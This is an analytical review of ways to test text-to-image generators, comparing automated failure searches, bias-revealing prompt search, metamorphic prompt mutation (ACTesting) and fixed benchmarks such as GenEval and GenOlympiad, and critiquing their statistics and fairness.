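FailureAtlas generates 25 images for each prompt it tests. A vision-language judge, Qwen2-VL-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions about the object and each attribute. The wrong options come from the same category as the right one, and the judge can also choose "Others" or "Can not answer". If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the prompt counts as a failure.

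Testing the whole tree would take 184 million images, so FailureAtlas uses two shortcuts:

- **Pruning.** If "dog" fails, the tool skips "jumping dog" and everything else below it, on the assumption that adding attributes makes a prompt harder.
- **Prediction.** A small neural network estimates each prompt's success rate from its words, and the tool tests the least promising prompts first. It retrains the network after every 10,000 prompts.

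The assumption behind pruning has exceptions. For example, "a red strawberry" can be easier to draw than "a strawberry". Such exceptions seem to be rare, since over 98% of the direct extensions of 1,000 failing prompts for SDXL Turbo also failed. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, pruning cut the number of prompts to 439,467, which still required 11 million images.

Prediction works because related prompts tend to fail together. If a generator can't draw an object in one kind of fast motion, it usually can't draw the same object in others. In the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tool found 10,000 failures after testing about 12,500 prompts. Of all the prompts it tested in that layer, 44% failed, so a random order would have found about 5,500 failures with the same number of images. The tool found 1.8 times as many, in one of the cleaner comparisons with random search.

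| Prompt contains | SD 1.5: tested | SD 1.5: failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | SDXL Turbo: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo, the better generator, has more failures in total because it passed more of the short prompts, which left more long ones to test. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals.

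### What a quarter of a million failures amount to

Longer prompts aren't easier, even though the failure rate drops from 84% with one attribute to 44% with two. The rate drops because the tool tests a pair of attributes only if the object passed with each of them separately.

The 80% bar also gets easier to clear as attributes are added, because it applies to all the answers together. Suppose the generator always draws the object correctly. With one attribute, the prompt fails if that attribute is wrong in more than 40% of the pictures. With two attributes, one can be wrong in up to 60% of the pictures and the prompt still passes if the other is always right. FailureAtlas therefore misses some cases in which two attributes interfere, which are among the most interesting failures.

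Other recorded failures are probably false. The judge agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes, and agreement was lowest for temperature, hardness and visual density. If the judge identified an attribute correctly less than 64% of the time, even perfect pictures of almost any object would usually fall below the bar. Chance adds more false failures, because a generator that draws an object correctly 85% of the time has a 16% chance of falling below the bar on 25 pictures.

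The bigger issue is that many failures have the same cause. A generator that can't make things oval will fail on oval cakes, oval mirrors and oval tables, and the tool counts each as a separate failure. The number of distinct defects is probably far below 247,430. Prediction adds to this repetition because it finds failures faster by looking for ones similar to those already found. A developer would learn more from a list of the attributes that fail with most objects, followed by the failing combinations that those attributes don't explain.

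Some individual examples are of this second kind. Flux.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera but had no trouble with other colours. SD3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when the prompt said pink, but could draw a purple one. Chen and colleagues studied these newer generators only through selected cases, so there are no totals for them.

They also checked whether failures are linked to scarce training data. They randomly sampled a million entries from LAION-2B-en, the captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and counted how often each object and attribute appeared. Those the generator drew badly were rarer on average. They attributed a failure to scarcity if the object or attribute's frequency was below some fraction of the average for its layer. A substantial share of the 162 failing objects met this criterion.

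That second result is weaker than it looks, because word frequencies are so uneven that most words are rarer than average, including many that the generator draws well. A better test would also measure the share of successful objects that fall below the same threshold. Some fairly common things also failed, such as badminton and sensors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding data may not fix a failure. Training the generator on extra pictures of half the rare objects, then testing it on all of them, would check this directly.

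### Cutting a failing prompt down

Testers can also start with a long prompt and find the smallest one that fails. Mi, Tang and colleagues do this in DyEval, a tool in which people judge the pictures and a language model uses their verdicts to write new prompts (*Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models*, 2024).

Once a prompt has failed, DyEval converts it to a scene graph, splits the graph in half and tests each half as a separate prompt. If a half fails, DyEval splits that half again. If both pass, the failure must come from a combination of parts from both halves, so DyEval keeps one half in the prompt while it splits the other. For a prompt with eight parts, only one of which causes the failure, this takes about six tests. However, one unrepresentative image can send the search into the wrong half.

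The wider search follows a tree of topics, with five prompts per topic and four images per prompt. For example, "spatial relationships" leads to "size comparison and scaling" and then to "relative size comparison with animals". Mi and colleagues found up to 2.56 times as many failures this way as when the language model wrote the same number of prompts, 65, without feedback. The largest gain was on Stable Diffusion 1.5. People could choose which topics to pursue, so the gain reflects human guidance as well as feedback. The count of 65 also excludes the extra prompts that DyEval uses to cut failures down.

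### Searching for prompts that bring out bias

Bias-Guided Prompt Search looks for ordinary-sounding prompts that don't mention gender or race but produce pictures of mostly one group. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, have a language model write each prompt, and at every step they keep the versions with the highest

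log P(s) + λ · log p̄(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text s, and p̄(s) is the average predicted probability, over ten starting noises, that the picture will show the target group. The weight λ sets how much the search may sacrifice natural wording for bias. At λ = 10, raising p̄ from 50% to 90% offsets a drop in the sentence's probability by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. At λ = 100, almost any sentence becomes acceptable.

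A simple classifier predicts the gender or race from the generator's internal activations partway through, so the search doesn't need finished pictures. One prompt still takes about 20,000 passes through the generator's network, roughly as much computation as 400 finished pictures.

Plitsis and colleagues presented the work at ICML in 2026. Their main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions of it that other researchers had treated for bias, one by fine-tuning and one with a method called DiffLens. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the target gender:

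| Prompts | Men: original | Men: fine-tuned | Men: DiffLens | Women: original | Women: fine-tuned | Women: DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% | 47% | 51% | 69% |
| Language model, neutral | 69% | 59% | 44% | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Language model told to skew subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% | 46% | 41% | 65% |
| Search (λ = 100) | 91% | 76% | 67% | 66% | 42% | 71% |

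The fine-tuned model looks balanced on the hand-written prompts, but prompts from the search produce 76% men, so the fine-tuning worked mainly for prompts like the hand-written ones. This is the paper's most important finding, but it is only partly due to the search. A language model that was only told to skew the pictures reached 73%, and the difference is within the margin of error. On the same model, the search for women reached only 42% women, less than the hand-written prompts did. The search made a clear difference for men on the DiffLens version and for women on the original model.

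Results on newer generators were mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL, the search reached 95% men and 83% women at its strongest setting, compared with 90% and 50% for the instructed language model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the search did much better for women (64% against 44%) and about equally well for men. But the instructed language model did better for both genders on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Flux, it reached 81% men and 68% women, while the search reached at most 68% and 53%. Plitsis and colleagues used only one starting noise per candidate on these two generators to save computation, which may have hurt the search.

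They did not compare the methods using the same amount of computation. With the computation needed for one searched prompt, a tester could have the language model write 40 prompts, generate ten pictures from each and keep the prompt whose pictures are most skewed. This baseline could be hard to beat.

The search also produces prompts that get around the rule against mentioning gender. In the main tests, between 10% and 22% of its prompts at λ = 100 revealed the gender, and the researchers had to remove them. One of the published examples still describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being".

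Results for single prompts are rough because each rests on about ten pictures. A medical professional holding a stethoscope came out male in 67% of pictures, and one holding a clipboard in 30%. If the counts were 6 of 9 and 3 of 10, Fisher's exact test gives an 18% probability of a gap at least that large by chance, so the difference is only weak evidence that the clipboard had an effect. Patterns across many prompts are more believable, such as the link between words like "focusing" and pictures of men.

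Prompts found by the search can also help repair a generator. Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model further on such prompts and then ran the search again. At λ = 100, 47% of the model's images showed men, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary occupation prompts.

### Why a search can't give an error rate

The failure rate in ordinary use is an average over prompts, weighted by how often people use each one, but a search ignores these weights. The prompt about the cat fighting fish fails 97% of the time, but if it makes up one request in a million, it adds only about one bad picture per million. The share of failures among the prompts a search tries is also a poor estimate of this rate, because it rises when the search improves, even if the generator stays the same.

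A tester can estimate how much a failure matters by counting how often the kind of request that triggers it appears in a sample of real users' prompts. For example, SD3.5 Large Turbo often fails when a prompt specifies a number of tools, such as five pairs of scissors. If one prompt in 500 specifies a number of tools and half of the resulting pictures are wrong, the defect affects one picture in 1,000.

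## Designed mutations compared with random ones

Designing mutation operators takes work, and searching with feedback requires many images. Random changes to a prompt take almost no effort, so testers should know how much the extra work improves testing. The main direct evidence comes from the ACTesting experiment, in which Gu and colleagues compared their three operators with random synonym replacement.

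### ACTesting against random synonyms

Each of the 4,062 captions appears in seven sets of prompts, and five generators each produced one picture per prompt, which makes 4,062 × 7 × 5 = 142,170 pictures. This total assumes that every set is complete, although removal applies only to captions with more than one triple. The generators, all old by now, were Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 2, the DeepAI Image Generator, Alibaba's Wan Xiang and OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on Midjourney pictures.

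Gu and colleagues had no earlier tool to compare with, so they used random synonym substitution as the baseline.

The table shows averages calculated from the five generators' results. R-precision is the lenient check of whether a picture fits its own prompt better than 99 other captions. The last two columns give the share of prompted objects and relations that the detection models failed to find.

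| Prompts | R-precision | Missed objects | Missed relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 93.3% | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Random synonyms | 91.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Triple removed | 87.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% |
| Triple added | 86.5% | 36.0% | 33.8% |
| Object replaced | 78.0% | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| Object replaced, triple removed | not reported | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Object replaced, triple added | not reported | 46.2% | 36.6% |

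Gu and colleagues also report how often each set triggered an error. For objects, the rate was about 0.4 with synonyms, about 0.6 with removal or replacement, and up to 0.69 with addition. For relations, it was below 0.4 with synonyms, between 0.6 and 0.7 with removal or replacement, and 0.7 with addition.

From these rates, the paper reports an average error rate of around 60%, "1.75 times higher than the baseline". But 60% is 1.5 times the 40% baseline, and 1.75 times higher, taken literally, would be 110%. The results section is more careful and gives a rate of about 1.75 times the baseline (0.7 / 0.4) only for the addition operator.

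### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several other claims don't match the tables. According to the text, every operator made the generators miss substantially more objects and relations than the original captions did. But removing a triple lowered the share of missed relations on all five generators, for example from 32.3% to 29.9% on Stable Diffusion XL. It also slightly lowered the share of missed objects on DALL-E 2, from 20.6% to 19.3%.

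According to the text, replacing an object consistently reduced R-precision by 16.4% to 21.1%. That is true of four generators, but on DALL-E 2 the reduction was about 9.6%. The average reductions given for removal (7.5%) and addition (8.4%) are also closer to the table's averages without DALL-E 2 (7.6% and 8.3%) than to its averages over all five generators (6.7% and 7.4%). Most of the averages in the ablation study, which compares single operators with combinations, likewise fit only if DALL-E 2 is left out.

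Leaving DALL-E 2 out of the averages looks more like an oversight than an attempt to make the tool look better, because the omission sometimes makes the effect look smaller. Gu and colleagues write in the text that combining replacement with removal made the generators miss 31.3% more objects than removal alone, but the average increase is 45.8% with DALL-E 2 included. Perhaps they added DALL-E 2 late and didn't recalculate.

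According to the abstract, consistency between text and image drops by "up to 20%" compared with the baseline. In the table, the largest drop from the synonym prompts is 17.3%, on OpenJourney, and only drops from the original captions exceed 20%.

The paper also reports that all three operators outperform the baseline. They do on R-precision, though removal leads by only one point on DALL-E 2, which could easily be chance. On FID, which compares generated images with real photographs, the synonym baseline worsened scores more than the operator did in 4 of the 15 comparisons.

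Even with these corrections, replacing or adding objects lowered R-precision more than synonyms did on every generator, mostly by a wide margin.

### Two definitions of an error

A more serious problem is that Gu and colleagues seem to count errors differently for their own operators and for synonyms. They compare the source picture with the follow-up picture for their own operators, but for synonyms they count an error when the objects or relations in the output are "not exactly consistent with the input", which seems to mean that they check one picture against its own prompt.

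The reported baseline rate of about 0.4 fits this reading. If the checker misses each prompted object 20% of the time, independently, it will miss at least one object in 36% of pictures with two objects and 49% of pictures with three.

But a comparison of two pictures can fail because either picture is wrong. If 40% of single pictures are wrong, chance alone can make up to 64% of pairs disagree. The reported violation rate for replaced objects is about 60%. Chance explains the replacement result better than the removal and addition results, because the replacement relation checks the pictures in both directions. Removal and addition check only one direction, so they should produce fewer chance violations unless the pictures also contain many objects not in the prompt.

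The missed relations support the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues define them the same way for every set of prompts, and replacing an object raised them only from 33.2% to 34.6%. But the relation error rate, which has two definitions, rises from below 0.4 for synonyms to above 0.6 for replacement. Most of that gap probably comes from the change of definition, since the mutation barely affected how often the generators got a relation wrong.

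Comparing missed objects would have been fairer, since their definition doesn't change either, but the table has no column for synonyms. Gu and colleagues also didn't run the same prompt twice to measure how often pictures disagree by chance.

### What synonyms leave uncontrolled

Even with one definition of an error, synonym replacement would be an odd stand-in for random mutation. A good synonym is meant to leave the scene unchanged, so the new prompt should be about as easy for the generator as the original, and R-precision should hardly change. Comparing it with a prompt that adds an object shows that changing the scene matters more than changing the wording, which most people would already expect.

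ACTesting also makes many of its choices at random, so the experiment mostly compares changes of content with changes of wording, rather than random mutations with non-random ones.

Adding objects makes a prompt harder, whether they are chosen by design or at random. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight generators on prompts that combined one object with one to seven further concepts, such as a colour, a texture or another object, all drawn at random. It used 300 prompts for each number of further concepts. Every generator produced fewer fully correct pictures as that number rose, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced almost none with three. Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern with newer generators, whose success rate also approached zero on the study's most complex prompts.

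Part of this is expected, because a longer list gives the generator more chances to go wrong. But ACTesting measures missed objects as a share of all prompted objects, so the longer list alone can't explain why that share rose from 20.4% to 36.0% after an addition. Suppose a caption names two objects and the new triple adds a third. If the first two were drawn as well as before, the generators (or the detector) would have to miss the third 67% of the time to produce that average. Either the added objects were very hard to draw or detect, or they interfered with the others. Separate results for the old and new objects would settle this, but Gu and colleagues don't report them.

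Replacement doesn't change the number of objects but often creates combinations that are rare in photographs. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on artificial scenes to separate such influences. Scene complexity mattered more than how unevenly individual concepts appeared in training, but the ability to draw new combinations collapsed as they withheld more combinations from the training data. Replacements picked at random from a word list would also produce many unfamiliar combinations, so they might do as much damage as ACTesting's replacements, and the synonym baseline can't rule this out.

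Removal gave the oddest results. The share of missed objects rose on four of the five generators, from 18.3% to 31.2% on Stable Diffusion XL, even though a shorter prompt should be easier and missed relations fell. Perhaps the sentences that ACTesting rebuilt from the remaining triples were worse prompts than the original human-written captions. Or the checker may have kept looking for objects that the new prompt no longer named. If the rebuilt sentences were the cause, they would also explain some of the increase after replacement and addition.

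In ACTesting's ablation study, two changes caused more errors than one, and the rate of missed objects reached 46.2% when ACTesting both replaced an object and added a triple. Two random changes would presumably also cause more errors than one, so the study doesn't show whether designed mutations work better than random ones.

### Harder prompts, more faults and cheaper faults

"Designed mutations work better" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

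The data support the claim that mutated prompts are harder when the mutation is a replacement or an addition. R-precision fell further than with synonyms on all five generators, and the generators missed many more objects than with the original captions. Some of the effect may come from the rebuilt sentences, or from the checking models being worse at strange scenes, but the effect is too large and consistent to be chance. For removal, the evidence is mixed.

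Gu and colleagues have no data on whether designed mutations reveal more distinct faults than random ones. They show two examples of each type of error, but they don't count how many separate weaknesses each set of prompts exposed. That count matters because a thousand pictures with a missing person could all have the same cause.

Software testers learned from fuzzing, a method that feeds a program many randomly altered inputs to make it crash, that such counts can be badly misleading. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) collected 57,142 crashing inputs that a popular tool had classified as unique. They then applied the developers' later repairs one by one to see which crashes each prevented, and found that nine repairs prevented them all. One of the two fuzzers they compared found many more "unique" crashes than the other, but was only slightly more likely to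 find more bugs in a given run.

The same thing happens with neural networks. *DeepGD* (2023), which presents a method for choosing test images for classifiers, gives an example of two test sets of equal size. The classifier fails on 70% of the first set and 40% of the second, but the second is the better test because its failures are more varied and may reveal more faults. By that standard, even a perfectly measured error rate of 0.7 wouldn't show that ACTesting is better than a baseline with 0.4.

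Without a count of faults, the experiment can't show that designed mutations reveal more faults per image, which is the claim that matters most to a tester with a limited budget. Even the number of reported errors per image depends on how many pictures each test needs. If the synonym check used as the baseline needs one picture, it reports 0.4 errors per image. A metamorphic test needs two, so rates of 0.6 to 0.7 errors per test come to only 0.30 to 0.35 per image, which is below the baseline. If all three operators share one source picture, a caption needs four pictures for three tests, and the figure rises to about 0.48, which is above the baseline.

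There is somewhat better evidence that choosing prompts cleverly can reduce the number of images needed to find failures. The prediction step in FailureAtlas let Chen and colleagues find failures almost twice as fast. Both sides of the comparison used the same pool of prompts, so neither had harder prompts to choose from. But many of those failures probably share a cause, so this doesn't show that the method finds distinct faults faster.

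### A fair trial

A better experiment would first define "designed". It could test whether changing objects reveals more than changing other words, or whether choosing the new object by a rule reveals more than picking it at random. Only the second comparison would test ACTesting's adaptability density.

The design of *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) suits the second question. The paper combines five ways of changing a text with four ways of choosing which words to change. Three estimate how much each word influenced the model's answer, and the fourth chooses at random. Since each type of change is used with both guided and random choices, it can't explain a difference between guided and random results.

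For image generators, the trial could run as follows:

1. Take 2,000 source prompts and divide them into 20 batches of 100. Use the same batches for the designed and the random mutations.
2. For every designed mutation, make a random one from the same source prompt. If the design replaces the stone with a bench, the random version replaces the same stone with any object from the same vocabulary. Both new prompts must have the same number of objects and relations and nearly the same length.
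3. Write both prompts with the same sentence builder, and remove prompts that make no sense without knowing which method produced them.
4. Give each method 500 images per batch. Source pictures, repeats and any pictures used to guide the choice all count towards the 500.
5. Check all the pictures with the same checker and the same definition of an error.
6. Have people confirm the reported errors and group them into distinct faults, again without knowing which method produced them.

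To answer the first question, the second step would instead compare replacing an object with replacing some other word.

*ConceptMix* is a partial model for generating the random mutations. It used a language model to reject contradictory prompts, such as a triangle-shaped person, but kept merely unrealistic ones, such as a glass horse. However, the difficulty level in *ConceptMix* sets the total number of concepts, not the number of objects. A prompt with three extra concepts might describe one large red glass vase or a scene with several objects, so the trial would have to match the number of objects separately.

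The trial needs 20,000 images per generator, fewer than the 28,434 that ACTesting used for each. If the checker rejects 40% of them, people have to review 8,000 images, which takes about 22 hours at ten seconds each. Reviewing a sample of the accepted images would show how many errors the checker missed. This amount of labelling is realistic, since people labelled every image for *FineGRAIN* (2025), roughly 17,000 to 20,000 in total. *FineGRAIN* tested five generators for 27 specific kinds of failure, with 25 to 30 prompts per kind and five images per prompt from each generator.

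The reviewers should answer a separate question about each object and relation. When Wu and colleagues asked people for an overall verdict and then for answers about individual concepts, the verdict and the answers contradicted each other in about 9% of cases.

Deciding what counts as one fault is the hardest part, because nobody can repair a generator line by line and see which failures disappear. A workable substitute is to define each fault by a short description that predicts new failures, such as "the person disappears when the prompt adds an animal". The tester writes new prompts that fit the description, generates pictures with new seeds, and keeps the fault only if it appears more often than it does with similar prompts that don't fit. Two people will still sometimes group the same failures differently, so it would help to have a second team repeat the grouping. *DeepGD* groups failures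 automatically by their visual features, which is quicker but would need checking before anyone relied on it for generated pictures.

It also gives a formula for comparing methods on a fixed budget:

faults found / min(number of tests, total number of known faults)

Suppose each method uses 500 images, enough for far more than 40 tests, and together they find 40 faults. The designed mutations find 30 of them (75%) and the random ones find 24 (60%). They have 14 faults in common, so the random mutations find 10 that the designed ones miss, and a tester might do best to use both.

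The trial uses 20 batches because a single run can be badly misleading. Klees and colleagues describe one run in which the standard fuzzer found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a newer one found about 800. Over 30 runs, the standard fuzzer's median was 400 and the newer one's was nearly 1,250. In the trial, each batch gives one pair of fault counts, so a statistical test can check whether one method finds more faults more consistently than chance would explain. *SoK* (2024), a later paper on how to evaluate fuzzers, repeats the advice to run enough trials, test the difference statistically and judge a tool by the bugs it finds.

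The better-performing method can also change as testing continues. On one program in the study by Klees and colleagues, the newer fuzzer led by a median of 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but trailed by 8 to 14 after a day. Designed mutations might similarly find the obvious weaknesses quickly and then keep rediscovering them, while random ones catch up. The trial should therefore report the number of distinct faults after 100, 200 and 500 images, not just at the end.

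The starting input can also affect the comparison. The newer fuzzer's large lead on another test disappeared when both tools started from a small valid file instead of an empty one. The equivalent check for image generators is to repeat the trial with source prompts other than MS-COCO captions. A method that does well on short descriptions of everyday photographs may have no advantage on the long, stylised prompts that many people write.

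## Mutated prompts compared with hand-written test suites

Developers usually evaluate a new generator with a fixed test suite, which is a list of prompts that people wrote in advance or filled in from templates. Every generator gets the same list. Each prompt comes with questions or checks that the tester uses to judge whether the picture matches the prompt.

### GenEval, from 0.61 to 0.90

*GenEval* builds its 553 prompts from templates for six tasks. One template is "A photo of a [colour] [object]", and others cover two objects, counting, position and pairs of coloured objects. It fills them at random with the 80 object classes of MS-COCO, 11 colours, numbers from two to four and four positions. These values also specify what the picture should show, so nobody has to write the expected results separately.

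Each generator draws four pictures per prompt, and a picture counts as correct only if everything in it matches the prompt. The overall score is the average over the six tasks. In 2023, DeepFloyd IF-XL scored highest, at 0.61. It drew a single object correctly in 97% of pictures, but placed two objects correctly in only 13%.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent generators score about 0.90 on GenEval. Much of the missing 0.10 is probably due to errors by GenEval's ageing checker. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge pictures made from prompts that a language model had expanded, the four best generators scored between 94.8% and 96.7%. Chance could easily produce that 1.9-point gap with one picture for each of 553 prompts. GenEval can therefore no longer rank the best generators, and *EPIC*, for example, treats its GenEval results as secondary.

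### The hardest prompts people could find

Hu and colleagues built GenOlympiad, released in October 2026, from prompts that the best generators still fail. Its 801 tasks cover nine abilities. The researchers wrote examples of good and bad tasks by hand, and an AI agent running Claude Opus 5 used them to draft about 1,600 more. Five generators then attempted the drafts. A task stayed in if at least two generators received a score, fewer than three got full marks, and the average was below 35 out of 100, or up to 60 if at least one generator scored zero.

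The prompts average 199 words. One describes 23 dice that add up to 131. The checker first asks a vision-language model easy questions, such as whether the tops of the dice are clearly visible, and the picture scores zero if it fails any of them. The hard questions are whether there are 23 dice and whether they add up to 131.

Vision-language models are bad at answering such questions in a single step. For 557 of the tasks, the checker therefore has Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the evidence on the picture, in this example by drawing a box around each die. The model checks whether each box contains a die and tries again if not. It then reads the number on each die, and an ordinary program does the counting and adding.

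The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the picture passes every hard question. The relaxed score gives partial credit. If the two dice questions had equal weight, a picture with 23 dice that add up to 128 would get 0 under strict scoring and 50 under relaxed scoring.

Marking the evidence raised the checker's agreement with people to 91.5% on 117 questions that needed it, from 68.4% when the model answered directly. In a larger check of 365 questions, the checker rejected 13 of the 187 answers that people passed (7.0%) and accepted 4 of the 178 that people failed (2.2%). That miss rate is far below the 35% for Gemini-2.5-Pro in *UniGenBench++*, though the questions were different. Hu and colleagues fed the human answers into the same scoring program, so the agreement doesn't show whether the program's questions capture everything in the prompt.

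### What the generators scored

Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image generator, 23.9, and a relaxed score of 40.0. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 strict and 29.6 relaxed, close to Seedream 5.0 Pro's 15.1 and 28.4. No open model had a strict score above 3.5.

The table gives strict scores. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 twice on the original prompts and once on prompts that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten.

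| Ability | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5, first run | GPT-Image-2.5, second run | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Twelve rhyming lines ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 62.2 |
| Hidden computation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 55.8 |
| Counterfactuals | The last-placed football team celebrates | 27.8 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 33.0 |
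| Symbols | A molecule drawn from its chemical notation | 25.6 | 20.5 | 13.5 | 30.4 |
| Long-range consistency | The same rings in every panel of a comic | 24.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 27.2 |
| Quantity and precision | An exact reading on a ruler | 17.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 24.3 |
| Physics | Water jets landing at the right distances | 13.1 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| Space and 3D | A scene in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
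| World knowledge | The flags of particular countries | 10.5 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 17.8 |
| Overall | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 33.0 |

The overall score barely changed between the two runs, but the score for symbols dropped by 7 points, so small differences in the score for a single ability mean little.

When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the strict score for hidden computation rose from 6.5 to 55.8, so GPT-Image-2.5 can often draw the dice once another model has worked out the numbers. A second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score at 15.1, which suggests that the gain came from GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning rather than tidier wording. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code and can search the web, scored 40.5, although its pictures were less attractive.

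Hu and colleagues tried to avoid this by stating in their instructions that a task is weak if an agent can compute the result and put it into a simpler prompt. The jump to 55.8 suggests that many such tasks remained.

The ranking also depends on how Hu and colleagues chose the tasks. They filtered them using five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and acknowledge that this lowers those two models' scores. Each hand-written example also showed a typical failure of GPT-Image-2. If GPT-Image-2.5 shares some of those weaknesses, the suite puts it at a disadvantage against Nano Banana Pro.

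### The cost of the answer key

With mutation, a tester writes one rule per operator and can apply it to any number of prompts. For example, the rule "everything in the first picture must also be in the second" works for 100 captions or 100,000. *MetaLogic* concludes that its method requires less computation than existing evaluations. But each test needs two pictures, and catching mistakes that appear in both still requires an answer key.

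For a fixed suite, the work needed to produce the answer key depends on what the prompts describe. *M3T2IBench* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) generated 10,000 prompts from structured records, so the key took no extra work, as in GenEval. The prompts cover only objects, colours, numbers and four positions, and the template produces ungrammatical phrases like "three bench, one boat". Checking the images still takes some care. If the prompt describes a white, a black and a red bench, the program must match each description to a bench in the picture, so it tries every possible matching and keeps the best one.

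*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is an expensive test suite that covers qualities such as visual storytelling, which no simple program can check. Language models drafted the 1,000 prompts, and professional artists rejected or rewrote the weak ones. The researchers then trained a judge model on labels from 80 annotators from art academies, with at least three independent reviews per picture. The judge model's rankings agree closely with those of experts (a correlation of 0.92), but few testers have the resources to repeat this process for a new set of prompts.

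GenOlympiad reduces human labour by having Claude Opus 5 write a checking program for each task. But checking each picture requires an average of 59.5 readings by a vision-language model, or nearly 48,000 for one run of the suite.

### What each approach can find

Expert prompts can expose failures that object swaps can't, because a mutation tool can only test what its source prompts contain and its checker can detect. For example, one GenOlympiad prompt describes a boat carrying a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun. ACTesting could replace the boat with a table, and its detector could then check for a compass and a table, but none of its relations covers the direction of the needle. Nor do they cover the sum of the dice or the structure of a molecule.

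A fixed suite covers very few combinations. FailureAtlas can form over 7 million prompts, far more than any fixed list contains. Fixed suites also often contain near-duplicate prompts. *TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to compare the prompts within each of several suites and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.85. In many suites, fewer than 60% of the prompts were distinct.

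That figure probably exaggerates the repetition. Wei and colleagues point out that CLIP often can't distinguish a prompt for a boy below a bee from one for a bee below a boy. SemVarBench consists of sentences like these, which are different tests even when CLIP can't tell them apart.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Hu and colleagues told their agents to treat counting apples and counting pears as one task. By that standard, most object swaps are duplicates. But generators can fail on particular objects. Bananas had the lowest agreement in MetaLogic's counting tests, and Flux.1-dev often failed on grey cameras but managed other colours. A suite with one counting task per mechanism would miss such failures unless it included the right object.

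Mutation is also better at finding the cause of a failure. Another GenOlympiad prompt describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south, towards the noon sun. If the needle points the wrong way, the generator may have drawn an ordinary compass like those in its training data, as Hu and colleagues suspect, or it may be bad at aiming needles at a target. Changing only the rule, to make the compass an ordinary one, would help to separate these explanations.

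The drafting agents are instructed to test a task by making its unusual rule normal again. If the task is still hard, its difficulty lies elsewhere. The agents also have to reduce large counts to five and reveal any number that the prompt withholds, to see whether the task becomes easy. These changes are mutations used to design a fixed suite.

A templated suite can also isolate causes if its prompts vary systematically. GenEval's position prompts cover all four directions about equally, which revealed that IF-XL tended to put the first-named object on the left.

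### Leakage into training data

Once a suite is public, its prompts can end up in training data. In 2025, *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* found that BLIP3o-60k, a public training set of GPT-4o images, contained 7,000 text-image pairs that nearly duplicated GenEval's templates. These pairs raised GenEval scores, while the score on another suite, DPGBench, changed by only 0.05 points.

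*IGenBench* (2026), a test suite for infographics, describes a way to detect leakage. The researchers repeated the test with 100 infographics published after the release of the ten generators in the study. Most generators scored about the same as before, but GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.52 to 0.29, which the researchers call a possible sign of contamination. Harder infographics are unlikely to explain the drop, since they should have lowered the other scores too.

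One of the best arguments for mutation is that it produces new prompts, but swapping objects gives less protection than it seems to against generators trained on a test's sentence patterns. The training pairs in BLIP3o-60k followed GenEval's templates, so a generator trained on them has already been trained on those patterns. Replacing "a blue cow" with "a green bench" keeps the pattern, so a mutation has to change the sentence structure to avoid it.

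Leakage can also mislead a tester who uses mutation. ACTesting starts from MS-COCO captions, which have been public for years. If a generator was trained on a caption and its photograph, it may do unusually well on the source prompt. Any change to the prompt would then appear to hurt performance because the new prompt is unfamiliar.

*DynT2I-Eval* (2026) continually generates new prompts instead of using a fixed list. It breaks long image descriptions into parts such as subject, environment and logic, then samples new combinations at four levels of difficulty. For each combination, a language model writes a prompt and a checklist, so every prompt still has its own answer key.

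### Ranking generators, this year and later

A fixed suite is better for ranking generators, because they all face the same prompts and the score rises steadily as they improve. A violation rate can be equally low for a generator that nearly always draws the man and one that nearly never does. A search makes violation rates even harder to compare, because it chooses different prompts for each generator.

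Even so, a fixed list doesn't guarantee a fair ranking. Abdoli and colleagues note that on two older suites, DrawBench and PartiPrompts, the generators' ranking can change substantially depending on which category of prompt the tester emphasises. In GenOlympiad, the checker gives no score when it can't mark the evidence reliably, and this happens more often with weaker generators, so two generators' averages can cover different tasks.

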